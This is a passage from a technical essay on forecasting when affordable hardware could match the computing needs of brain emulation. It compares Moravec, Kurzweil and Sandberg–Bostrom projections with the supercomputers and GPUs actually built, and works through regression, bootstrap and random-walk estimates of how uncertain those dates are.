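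The later date is doubtful because the curve's growth rate depends on the time since August 1995, which is simply the month when the records begin. Nothing special happened to processors that month, but the formula makes growth infinitely fast then and ever slower afterwards. It gives a doubling time of six months in 1996, half of Moravec's already short figure for the period. Someone with records from 1985 would probably fit a different exponent and get a different date. Wang and colleagues used the curve to look only about 100 months ahead, which is much safer.

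The two analyses also disagree widely about past growth on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues' doublings imply a 64-fold rise between December 1999 and October 2020, while Jones's growth rates imply only about a 14-fold rise. Both analyses show a slowdown, however.

### Slow periods have ended before

Sandberg and Bostrom tested whether the growth rate had changed by fitting lines to 20-year stretches of their data on MIPS per dollar. The times for a tenfold increase fell into groups of roughly 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years. Growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s and then recovered. A forecaster working in the late 1980s could have concluded that growth was stalling, just before its fastest period began.

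These differences can move the crossing date by decades. For 10^18 FLOPS and a budget of $1 million, Sandberg and Bostrom's formula for ordinary computers gives 2042 with the overall decade time of 5.6 years. A decade time of 3.5 years gives 2029, 4.4 years gives 2035, and 8.7 years gives 2062. Sandberg and Bostrom considered any decade time between 3.5 and 8.7 years plausible for the future.

Moravec had a similar reason for doubting predictions of a slowdown. In the mid-1970s, he recalled, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chips were near their limits. The smallest details were about three micrometres across, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them, and the engineers expected that chips would soon produce too much heat. They then switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and found better insulators, and progress sped up. When similar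 warnings appeared in 1996, Moravec expected the same to happen again.

This time the warnings were partly right. The 1996 articles warned about rising heat and electrons leaking out of tiny transistors, the problems that ended Dennard scaling about a decade later. But transistors kept shrinking, far below the 0.1 micrometres that worried people in 1996. Moravec expected new devices that exploit the wave behaviour of electrons to take over if transistors failed, but such devices have not replaced transistors in commercial processors.

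### S-shaped curves and physical limits

Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. The simplest version of this S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, whose growth rate is

r × (1 − y ÷ K)

where r is the initial growth rate, y is current performance and K is the limit. When performance is 1% of the limit, growth is only 1% slower than at the start. At 10% of the limit it is 10% slower, and at half the limit it has fallen by half. On a logarithmic chart, the line therefore stays almost straight until the last order of magnitude and then flattens quite suddenly. Scatter in the data can easily hide a 10% fall in the growth rate, so a good straight-line fit offers little reassurance that the limit is far away.

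The forum post on super-exponential growth accepts that each technology follows an S-shaped curve but argues that a new one takes over when the old one flattens, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. On this view, a doubling time estimated from recent graphics chips describes only one technology, and projections based on it will underestimate long-run growth. The history of computing before 2000 supports this, but it does not guarantee that a successor will be ready in time. A gap of ten or twenty years between technologies would delay the crossing date by about as long.

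Physics limits how far any sequence of technologies can go. Sandberg and Bostrom mention the speed of light, the size of molecules and, above all, heat. They cite a 2004 study by DeBenedictis, who expected heat to become the main obstacle for large parallel machines and estimated that supercomputers built along existing lines would peak at 10^18 to 10^21 FLOPS. He thought every 5 to 8 trillion FLOPS could eventually cost one dollar a year.

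At that price, 10^18 FLOPS would cost less than $200,000 a year, so this limit would not prevent a $1 million project from simulating the brain's neurons and their pulses. But 10^22 FLOPS, the target for a model of the electrical activity within neurons, would cost more than a billion dollars a year. Sandberg and Bostrom's date of 2068 for doing this with $1 million therefore depends on a new kind of hardware that is more than a thousand times as cost-effective. They list candidates such as superconducting and optical circuits, but say that what could replace semiconductors is conjectural.

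Growth could also end for economic reasons, which Sandberg and Bostrom thought more likely. Companies will invest less in improving computers if people no longer need faster ones or if factories become too expensive. Nagy and colleagues quote an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years. Growth in memory capacity slowed well before reaching any fundamental limit. According to the MIRI article, the capacity of a memory chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard disks became steadily cheaper for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011 and prices rose.

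Prices can also fall without any improvement in the chips. One commenter on the forum post pointed to reports that 80 to 90% of the price of Nvidia's AI chips was profit. Selling them at cost would make computing five to ten times cheaper, but this can happen only once. Another commenter replied that the reported costs leave out research, without which the chips would stop improving, and may also leave out testing and packaging.

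### From processors to graphics chips

Graphics processing units (GPUs) began as chips for drawing images in computer games. They perform the same simple operation on many numbers at once, which also suits neural networks. By 2017, GPUs gave more FLOPS per dollar than ordinary processors, supercomputers or rented cloud computers (AI Impacts, 2017).

Switching to GPUs raises the line as well as changing its slope. In a footnote to their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate about whether consumer GPUs already cost as little as $0.20 per billion FLOPS. That is 5,000 MFLOPS per dollar, about 1,500 times what their trend line gives for ordinary computers that year. If a brain emulation could use all of this performance, every crossing date on that line would come 20 years earlier, so 2042 would become 2022. However, GPU figures are usually theoretical peaks, and real programs rarely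 get close to them.

If a series contains mostly ordinary processors before 2006 and mostly GPUs afterwards, the one-time gain from changing hardware raises the fitted yearly growth rate, and the projection extends that higher rate into the future. Fitting GPUs separately is safer.

Growth rates for GPUs also depend on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Scientific programs often need 64 bits, while neural networks work well with 16 or fewer, and a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. These are the main estimates:

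| Hardware | Source | Performance measured per dollar | Annual growth | Decade time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, 2006–2020 | Bergal | Geekbench score | 16% | 16 |
| GPUs, up to 2017 | AI Impacts | 32-bit FLOPS | 15–26% | 10–16 |
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | Epoch AI | 32-bit FLOPS | 33% | 8.2 |
| Best GPU of each month | Epoch AI | 32-bit FLOPS | 26% | 9.8 |
| GPUs used in AI research | Epoch AI | 32-bit FLOPS | 40% | 6.9 |
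| GPUs with 16-bit figures | Epoch AI | 16-bit FLOPS | 35% | 7.6 |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Operations × bits | 49% | 5.8 |

The four rows for 2006 to 2021 come from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 GPUs. AI Impacts looked only at the cheapest computing available, and comparing its estimate with Epoch AI's figure for the best GPUs, instead of all GPUs, removes most of the gap between them. The 40% figure is based on 26 GPUs, and Epoch AI suspected that AI researchers had simply started to buy better ones.

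AI Impacts also found that 64-bit performance per dollar had not improved in five years and had even gotten worse. It thought manufacturers were giving up 64-bit performance to improve 32-bit performance, which most of their customers cared about more. A forecaster who needed 64-bit arithmetic would have seen the trend stop, even though the 32-bit performance of the same chips was still improving.

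For the newest estimate, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers does not count as faster. Even so, growth was 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave this figure in November 2026. A comparison over a longer period gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, an increase of 49% a year over nine years.

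This is very close to the 51% a year that Sandberg and Bostrom found for MIPS per dollar, but the two figures measure different things, so the match does not show that AI chips have put computing back on its old line. MIPS ratings come from running general-purpose programs, while Epoch AI's figures come from manufacturers' specifications for the arithmetic that neural networks use most. Part of the recent gain comes from tensor cores, which the P100 did not have and which do little except multiply grids of numbers. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the 16-bit speed of AI chips rose by 36% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and number formats designed for AI. Epoch AI also mixes two kinds of price. It counts what Google and Amazon pay to have their own chips made, but what customers pay for Nvidia's.

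So AI chips are better understood as a new trend than as a continuation of the old one, and whether the new trend applies depends on what the computer has to run. A neural network that performs the brain's tasks mostly multiplies grids of numbers, so 49% a year is a reasonable starting point. An emulation of individual neurons spends much of its time sending signals along irregular connections, and tensor cores speed up little of that work. Epoch AI's 33% a year for 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs is probably closer, and may still be too high if memory is the bottleneck. A thousandfold improvement takes 17 years at 49% a year and 24 years at 33%.

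## How uncertain the projected date is

The projected date is uncertain even after a forecaster has chosen a series, a straight line and a target. The fitted slope is only an estimate, machines lie above and below the line, the growth rate may change, and the target may be wrong by several orders of magnitude. To show the size of each error, this section uses the project that has $1 million and needs 10^18 FLOPS. Sandberg and Bostrom's trend for ordinary computers gives a date of late 2042 for that project.

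### The line and the machines around it

A confidence interval for the regression line gives a range for the average benchmark score of machines in a given year, while a prediction interval gives a range for a single machine's score. More data narrows the confidence interval, but the prediction interval cannot become narrower than the scatter among individual machines.

In The Shape of Code's *cpu frequency not relevant to spec benchmark performance* (2025), Derek Jones fits a straight line to 9,161 scores on the 2017 version of SPEC's integer test. The scores scatter around the line because manufacturers sell systems with a range of performance. At the average date, the standard error of the line's height is the scatter divided by the square root of the number of results, or about 1/96 of the scatter. Even if many of those results are near-duplicates that add little information, the forecaster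 knows the line's height far more precisely than the next machine's score.

To get a prediction interval, Wang and colleagues add the variance of the machines around the trend to the variance of the trend. For a high-end machine at the start of 2028, their 95% interval runs from 24.5 to 36.2 on their common scale. The top is about 1.5 times the bottom, a difference of about four years of progress at the rate their curve gives for 2028. They also tested the method by using the earliest fifth of the machines in the 2017 results to predict the rest. The typical error was about 20%, but the latest machine was little more than two years newer than that earliest fifth, and they gave the model each machine's number of cores, clock frequency and cache size.

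Neither interval quite fits a brain emulation project, because the project would buy neither an average machine nor one picked at random. But forecasters usually report the confidence interval, which is much narrower than the other one.

### From an error in height to an error in date

Both intervals are vertical on the chart, so the forecaster has to invert the regression to find the horizontal error in a crossing date. This means drawing the target as a horizontal line and noting where it enters and leaves the band around the trend. In *investr*, Greenwell and Schubert Kabban (2014) describe software for this problem, which statisticians call inverse estimation or calibration.

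Most of the theory comes from work on measuring instruments. Parker, Vining and colleagues give the example of a NASA test aircraft in *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*. In the laboratory, engineers set a control surface to known angles and record the electrical signal from a sensor. In flight, they have only the signal and work back to the angle. A forecaster does the same when working back from a target speed to a date, except that the date lies far outside the range of the data.

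The approximate variance of the crossing date is

Var(t*) ≈ (σ² ÷ b²) × [1/n + (t* − mean t)² ÷ S]

Here b is the slope, n is the number of machines, and σ is the standard deviation of their vertical distances from the line, in orders of magnitude. S is the sum of the squared distances between the machines' dates and their average date. The factor outside the bracket, σ ÷ b, converts vertical scatter into years. If machines typically lie half an order of magnitude from the line (a factor of about three) and the decade time is 5.6 years, this factor is 2.8 years. Inside the bracket, 1/n comes from the error in the line's height, and the other term comes from the error in its slope. The slope term grows with the square of the projected date's distance from the average date. To calculate the uncertainty for a single machine instead of the line, the forecaster adds 1 inside the bracket.

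Suppose the machines' dates run evenly from 1945 to 2005, with that scatter and slope, and the line reaches the target in 2043. The 95% intervals are then:

| Number of machines | Date when the line reaches the target | Date for a single machine at the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 2.3 years | ± 6.0 years |
| 1,000 | ± 0.7 years | ± 5.5 years |

Ten times as much data makes the date for the line look very precise and hardly changes the date for a machine.

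Regressing date on score, instead of score on date, gives the projected date without inverting the equation, but it biases the estimate. Least squares assumes that the variable on the right of the equation has no error, and here that variable would be the score. Parker and colleagues show that this "reverse regression" pulls estimates toward the middle of the data. In the example with 100 machines, it would put the crossing about 1.7 years too early, and adding more machines of the same kind would not help. In Parker and colleagues' simulations, the two methods gave almost identical intervals when the instrument was precise, but they only tested values inside the range of the calibration data. The bias grows with distance from the middle, so it matters more for a projection.

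### When the slope is poorly known

The approximate formula gives an interval that is symmetric around the projected date, but the true interval is asymmetric because the date depends on one divided by the slope.

Suppose the target is three orders of magnitude above the line at the average date, and the slope is 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. The crossing is then 30 years after the average date. If the 95% interval for the slope is 0.05 to 0.15, and the error in the line's height is negligible, the interval for the crossing is 20 to 60 years after the average date. The approximate formula gives 15 to 45 years, which is 5 years too early at the early end and 15 years too early at the late end.

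Fieller's theorem gives the exact interval for a ratio of two normally distributed estimates, and a crossing date is such a ratio. The difference between the exact and approximate intervals depends on g, the square of the ratio of the slope's margin of error to the slope. In the example, g is (0.05 ÷ 0.1)², or 0.25. When g is close to zero, the two intervals are nearly the same. As g approaches 1, the late end of the exact interval goes to infinity. When g is greater than 1, the data no longer rule out a flat or falling line, so the interval has no latest date. In one such case, Greenwell and Schubert Kabban's software returns two separate ranges, one with no beginning and one with no end, and a warning that the line is "not well determined".

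Fieller's theorem makes little difference for Sandberg and Bostrom's trend. Their interval for the decade time implies a g of about 0.003, which shifts the crossing date by a few months at most. The theorem is more useful for a forecaster who has only a few years of data on a new kind of chip.

### Resampling the data

Bootstrapping avoids these formulas. For a crossing date, it works like this:

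1. From a series of n machines, draw n at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some machines turn up two or three times, and about 37% not at all.
2. Fit a line to this sample and calculate its crossing date.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the dates is the interval.

The errors need not follow a normal distribution, and if the interval extends further after the projected date than before it, the results show this without any correction.

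Sandberg and Bostrom's bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years for the decade time gives dates from late 2040 to late 2044, a range of only four years.

This range is so narrow partly because the equation fixes performance in 2007 at 1 MIPS per dollar, so changing the slope rotates the line around that point. A line fitted to data rotates around the average date of the machines, which is further from the projected date. If the average were 1985, the same uncertainty in the slope would move the projected date by about three years in each direction instead of two.

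A larger problem is that every resample includes machines from all six decades, so each refitted line averages over the fast and slow periods in nearly the same proportions as the original. The resamples don't reflect the possibility that growth stays slow for the next 30 years, because the data contain no slow period that long. The bootstrap also treats the machines as independent, but those from the same year share chip technology and a market, so a hundred of them provide much less information about the trend than a hundred independent machines would.

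The bootstrap interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Sandberg and Bostrom's separate fits to 20-year stretches gave decade times of 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years, all outside the interval. Shorter stretches give noisier slopes, so a fit to a third of the machines over a third of the time should have an interval about five times as wide, or roughly 4.4 to 7.8 years. Chance could therefore explain the 4.4 years, but probably not the 8.7 or the 3.5.

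The crossing dates for the fastest and slowest groups, mid-2029 and late 2062, are 33 years apart instead of four. Sandberg and Bostrom attach "95% confidence" to this range of decade times, which is too strong a label for the two extreme groups of fits. The two dates are also not equally likely. To reach the target in 2029, computers would have to repeat their best pace for 22 years, about as long as the period that produced it. The 2062 date requires more than 55 years at the slowest pace, nearly three times as long as such a period. Ordinary processors have improved slowly since the mid-2000s, which makes such a long stretch of slow growth easier to believe than it was in 2008.

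SPEC's scores show an error that resampling could not have revealed. At the growth rate of the 1992 version, 26.2% a year, computers would have become about 2,200 times faster by 2025, but The Shape of Code puts the actual increase for the average desktop at a little over 100 times. The slopes fitted to the 1992 results would have stayed close to 26% however many times those results were resampled.

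### Shocks that do not cancel

Farmer and Lafond (2015) argue in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the usual regression is the wrong model because it assumes each year's departure from the trend line is temporary. If a new manufacturing process makes chips half as expensive as the trend predicts, manufacturers keep the process, and the next improvement starts from the lower price. The regression instead predicts that prices will be back on the line a year later.

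Farmer and Lafond therefore use a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (the drift), and n is that year's random shock. The effects of the shocks are permanent and add up, so the cost can move far from any trend line fitted to past data.

The random walk model changes the forecast as well as the size of its error. The forecast starts from the latest value, not from the fitted line. The best estimate of the drift is the average yearly change, which is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. The two-point growth rates that AI Impacts and Hertling calculated are therefore the right method under this model, provided that the end points are typical and accurately measured. In 2013, Farmer, Nagy and their colleagues preferred to forecast from the fitted line, but Farmer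 and Lafond later reported that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

The variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from the τ new shocks that will occur, each with a variance of K². The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which has a variance of K² ÷ m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, so the variance of this error is multiplied by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. For more distant dates, the error in the drift adds more uncertainty than the new shocks do.

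Their data on transistor prices cover 38 years, or 37 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. For a forecast 20 years ahead:

1. The expected change is 20 × −0.50, or −10, which means that the price falls by a factor of about 22,000.
2. The bracket is 20 + 400 ÷ 37, or 30.8. Multiplying by 0.24² gives a variance of 1.77 and a standard deviation of 1.33.
3. The 95% interval is about 2.03 standard deviations in each direction, or ± 2.7. Since these are natural logarithms, that is a factor of 15 either way, so the price falls by a factor of between 1,500 and 330,000.
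4. Dividing 2.7 by the yearly drift of 0.50 turns this into time. The price reaches a given level about 5.4 years earlier or later than expected.

#### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical data. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they picked a past year, estimated the drift and K from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible year gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

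The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond concluded that the shocks are not independent and that a good year tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter θ, the fraction of one year's shock that carries over into the next, and found that a θ of 0.63 matched the errors well at almost every forecast distance. With this θ, the transistor forecast is uncertain by 7.3 years in each direction instead of 5.4.

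The value of 0.63 for θ is less well supported than the rest of the model. Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the same errors it is supposed to explain, and when they estimated θ from each technology's own history, the average was only about 0.25. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. The correction is still worth using because the intervals were demonstrably too narrow without it.

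The test may also have been a little too easy. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had improved over the whole record, which excluded nuclear power and others whose costs stayed flat or rose. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies to exclude. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and only four are computer or electronic hardware. Progress also tended to be somewhat slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, and crossing dates are usually much further away than that.

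*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives more evidence that shocks persist. It relates the costs of 51 products to the total number of units ever produced. In about half the cases, an ordinary regression had errors so similar from one year to the next that the relationship might have been spurious. Modelling the yearly changes, as in a random walk, generally fit better. Lafond and colleagues caution that such tests are unreliable on short series. Their regressions use production instead of time, but the two are closely related because production of most of these goods grew at a fairly steady percentage rate.

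#### What this means for the 2042 date

Farmer and Lafond did not forecast brain emulation, but their formula gives a rough estimate of the error if FLOPS per dollar have the same K as transistor prices, 0.24. With 59 yearly changes, from 1944 to 2003, and a target 35.8 years away, the 95% interval is about 10 years in each direction if shocks are independent and about 14 years if θ is 0.63. The wider interval runs from 2029 to 2057, seven times as wide as the bootstrap range.

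The transistor's progress was unusually steady for a technology that improved so fast. Across the 53 technologies, K tends to be higher for those that improve faster, and a typical value for one improving as fast as FLOPS per dollar would be about 0.30. Using that value makes these intervals a quarter wider.

The same calculation can give a probability for any year, which is often more useful than an interval. With a K of 0.24 and a θ of 0.63, the project has about a 9% chance of affording 10^18 FLOPS by the start of 2035 and an 82% chance by the start of 2050.

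### Adding the uncertainty about the brain

These probabilities assume that 10^18 FLOPS is the right target. On the trend for ordinary computers, each tenfold change in the target moves the date by 6.4 years, which is more than the whole four-year range from the bootstrap. Few people who make brain estimates claim to be accurate to within a factor of ten. Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found three targets most plausible, and on the same trend computers would reach the highest 45 years after the lowest.

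An error in the starting point has the same effect as an error in the target. The hundredfold uncertainty in converting MIPS to FLOPS could therefore move the date by up to 13 years.

Errors in the trend and in the brain estimate are independent, because nothing about the price of chips depends on how neurons work. Their variances therefore add:

(total error)² = (error from the trend)² + (6.4 × error in the target)²

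The error in the target is in orders of magnitude, and the other two errors are in years. The random walk with a θ of 0.63 gives a standard deviation of 6.9 years for the trend. If the standard deviation of the brain estimate is one order of magnitude, the total is 9.4 years. If it is two, the total is 14.5 years, and knowing the future trend exactly would only reduce that to 12.7. Better statistics on processors can therefore do little to reduce the uncertainty in the date until neuroscientists have narrowed the target. The formula slightly understates the uncertainty for high targets, because they are reached later and the error from the trend grows with time.

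### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg combined these uncertainties in his 2014 simulation by drawing random values for everything he was unsure of. He ran 100,000 scenarios. In the hardware part of each one, the program did the following:

1. It picked a level of detail at random, centred on the electrical activity within neurons, and looked up the computing power this needs.
2. It picked a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely.
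3. It resampled a historical series on computing per dollar, compiled by Koh and Magee, and fitted an S-shaped curve.
4. It found the date, if any, at which the budget would buy enough computing power on that curve.

The other two parts concern scanning a brain and understanding it well enough to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg had no trend to extrapolate for these, so he assumed that serious research would begin at a random time within 30 years. Scanning would then succeed after about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten, and neuroscience would take a more variable time, with a standard deviation of 30 years. He took the latest of the three dates as the arrival of brain emulation.

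In 20% of all scenarios, the curve levelled off before computers were good enough, so emulation never arrived. Among the scenarios in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates were before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4% were before 2040. The last obstacle was hardware in 56% of these scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The median of 2064 is the date when the last of three requirements is met, not the date when hardware matches the brain. Sandberg acknowledges that two of the three rest on his own guesses. The hardware would be ready earlier in over 40% of the successful scenarios.

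Even the hardware part depends heavily on the choice of data. Replacing Koh and Magee's data with Nordhaus's 2001 series raises the share of scenarios in which hardware never suffices from 20% to 51%. The median date still moves earlier, to 2059, because it covers only the scenarios that succeed, and more of those that need the most computing power, which would have had late dates, now fail. When every scenario is counted, the median is between 2064 and 2080 with Koh and Magee's data, but there is no median date with Nordhaus's because fewer than half the scenarios ever succeed.

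Hardware delays or prevents emulation in about 65% of scenarios with the first dataset and 67% with the Nordhaus data, counting those in which hardware was never good enough. The share of scenarios in which hardware comes last falls from 56% to 32% with the Nordhaus data, but these percentages appear to cover only successful scenarios.

The simulation's hardware curves are very uncertain by 2100, when the 90% interval for computing per dollar spans 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, one dollar buys about 3 × 10^52 instructions per second. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter, so a one-dollar computer that fast would have to weigh about 300 kilograms even if it ran at that limit. The simulation also leaves out the cost of electricity, although some of its emulations would use more than the world generates.

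In another respect, the simulation understates the uncertainty. Sandberg resamples the data as in a bootstrap, so each scenario follows a smooth curve with no new shocks after the data end. He suggests a better version would let uncertainty about future growth increase with time, as in a random walk.

He also tried replacing the S-shaped curves with plain exponentials, which moved the median from 2064 to 2115. Exponentials never level off, so hardware always becomes good enough eventually, but the date came later because they followed the slower average growth of the whole record, while the S-shaped curves followed the faster growth of recent years. The middle half of the dates ran from 2053 to 2080 with S-shaped curves and from 2101 to 2129 with exponentials. These ranges do not overlap, although the data, targets and budgets were the same.

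## Past projections compared with the machines that were built

Several of the projected dates have passed, and others are close enough to check against existing machines. The table lists the main forecasts, with prices in the dollars of their time. Outcomes are measured in FLOPS except where the table mentions processors, and some would change with a different measure.

| Forecast | Target (operations per second) | Price | Predicted date | Outcome by late 2026 |
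|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10^12 | $1 million | about 1986 | Missed by more than ten years |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | before 2010 | Met in 2003 for $5.2 million |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | by 2030 | Met early by graphics cards, not by processors |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | tens of millions | about 2008 | Met |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | before 2030 | Just met by a graphics card in 2025, not by processors |
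| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2023 | Missed, about 120 times too slow in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2008 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2020 | Missed, about 250 times too slow in 2025 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, supercomputers | 10^15 | $100 million (printed as $1 million) | 2008 | Already true, since the line starts there |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, supercomputers | 10^18 | $100 million (printed as $1 million) | 2019 | Missed: 2022, for over $600 million |
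| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, ordinary computers | 10^15 | $1 million | 2023 | Met at supercomputer prices in 2022 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, ordinary computers | 10^18 | $1 million | 2042 | Open, roughly on course |

### Moravec's supercomputers

Moravec's first forecast was far too early. He predicted that $1 million would buy the necessary speed by 1986, and he later put that speed at about a trillion operations per second. In 1998, supercomputers that could do a few trillion still cost tens of millions of dollars. Part of the error came from the hundredfold burst he expected in the late 1970s. He had also assumed that $1,000 already bought a machine almost as fast as a PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In his 1998 paper, he dates the $1,000 computer with 1 MIPS to 1990.

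The 1988 forecast that a $10 million machine would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010 was too cautious. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) describes that speed as the power of ten thousand Cray 2s, a leading supercomputer of the time.

The fastest computer in the world passed 10^13 FLOPS (10 teraflops) by 2000 in peak speed, and in 2002 in measured speed. A machine's peak speed is the number of operations per second it would do if all its arithmetic units were busy on every tick of the clock. The Top500 list ranks machines by the lower speed they reach on the LINPACK benchmark. TOP500's *November 2002* (2002) gives IBM's ASCI White a peak of 12.3 teraflops and a measured speed of 7.2. ASCI White led the list from late 2000 until June 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator overtook it with a measured 35.9 teraflops, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*.

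Those machines cost far more than $10 million. Virginia Tech met Moravec's price condition in November 2003, six years before his deadline, by connecting 1,100 Apple desktop computers. TOP500 lists the cluster at 10.28 teraflops measured and 17.6 peak. R&D World's *Virginia Tech Builds 10 TeraFlop Computer* (2003) puts its cost at $5.2 million, which is about half Moravec's price and less than a tenth of the average for comparable systems.

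Roadrunner passed 10^15 FLOPS in 2008, a hundred times Moravec's 1988 target, although some later accounts say his forecast came true in 2008.

Moravec's projected growth rate was nearly right. The Cray 2, released in 1985, did about a billion operations per second. At his book's pace of tenfold every five years, supercomputers would have reached 10^13 in 2005, two years after Virginia Tech's machine did. Most of the six-year gap comes from the margin Moravec left himself by writing "before 2010".

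His 1998 forecast for supercomputers, which used the higher target of 10^14, also held up. Roadrunner had ten times that speed in 2008, but it cost about $100 million, more than the machines he had described.

### Supercomputers after 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom's line for supercomputers did much worse, although they fitted it to an unusually regular series. It projected that a $100 million machine would reach 10^18 FLOPS (one exaflop) in 2019.

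Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first exaflop machine on the list. It reached a measured 1.102 exaflops in May 2022, according to TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022). The U.S. Department of Energy (2019) had valued the contract at more than $600 million, including the development of new technology. For a budget of $600 million, Sandberg and Bostrom's line reaches an exaflop in 2016, so Frontier came about six years later than projected.

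The projected slope was too steep. Roadrunner delivered about 10 MFLOPS per dollar and Frontier about 1,840, a 180-fold improvement in 14 years. That is a tenfold improvement every 6.2 years, while Sandberg and Bostrom assumed one every 3.7 years. Better chips alone would have produced about the slower rate, but before 2008 the growing number of chips had also steepened the line.

Projections of speed regardless of price were also too high. For the 500th machine on the list, Sandberg and Bostrom's equation (with its unit corrected) predicts about 590 petaflops in November 2026. The actual speed was 2.857 petaflops, about 1/200 of the prediction, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Since 2008, the speed of the 500th-ranked machine has taken more than seven years to rise tenfold, instead of the 3.9 years Sandberg and Bostrom expected.

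Their line for ordinary computers, which rises tenfold every 6.4 years, has been more accurate even for supercomputers. It predicted that $1 million would buy 10^15 FLOPS in 2023. Frontier, which cost about $600 million, provided 1.8 × 10^15 FLOPS per $1 million in 2022, although nobody could buy just $1 million worth of the machine.

El Capitan, a newer machine at Lawrence Livermore, gives a similar result. Its contract was worth $600 million, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE's NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019). It runs at 1.809 exaflops, which works out to about 3 × 10^15 FLOPS per $1 million. If price-performance rises tenfold every 6.4 years from late 2024, when El Capitan first topped the TOP500 list, $1 million will buy 10^18 FLOPS in about 2041, compared with Sandberg and Bostrom's date of 2042.

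The Top500 list no longer includes the largest computers. LineShine in Shenzhen has led the list since June 2026, at 2.198 exaflops. Only 27 new machines joined in November, the fewest ever, because most new hardware goes into AI data centres that don't appear on the list. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the two biggest sites together have the computing power of 2.1 million H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. One H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the two sites together peak at about 2 × 10^21. The total for all 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks is 1.6 × 10^22. That exceeds the 10^22 FLOPS in Sandberg and Bostrom's model of electrical activity within neurons, but it is spread across all the sites, and the arithmetic is much less precise than LINPACK's.

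### What $1,000 buys

Moravec's best-known forecast was that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, before 2030. Ordinary processors are far slower than this. Moravec counted one point on the 1995 version of SPEC as 40 MIPS, so the highest score on that version, 46.6, equals about 1,900 MIPS. The curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to SPEC scores rises about 83-fold between 2000, when testers stopped using that version, and the end of 2026. This puts an ordinary processor at the end of 2026 at roughly 150,000 MIPS, less than 1/600 of the forecast speed.

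That estimate comes from scores for finishing one task quickly, so it may undervalue a chip with many cores. Multiplying it by 16, to count every core of a 16-core chip in full, still leaves a gap of about a factor of 40. At the growth rates of the past 20 years, processors will not close that gap by 2030.

The result is different for graphics cards. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,030 in 1998 dollars. Its peak speed depends on the numerical precision:

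| Bits per number | Peak operations per second | Compared with 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 1.6% |
| 32 | 1.05 × 10^14 | 105% |
| 16 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 210% |
| 4 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 1,700% |

Computing with shorter numbers is faster because the multiplying circuits are smaller, so more fit on a chip, and because each number takes less time to fetch from memory. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven and a 16-bit number about three. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values. Speed drops especially steeply at 64 bits because Nvidia's consumer cards have very few 64-bit circuits.

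At 32 bits, the card just meets Moravec's target, five years early. However, the $1,999 price covers only the card, and many buyers had to pay well over that. Manufacturers also count multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, although the card does this with one instruction. Counting instructions instead would halve the stated speed. That may be too harsh, because an older processor would have needed several more instructions to fetch the numbers and store the result.

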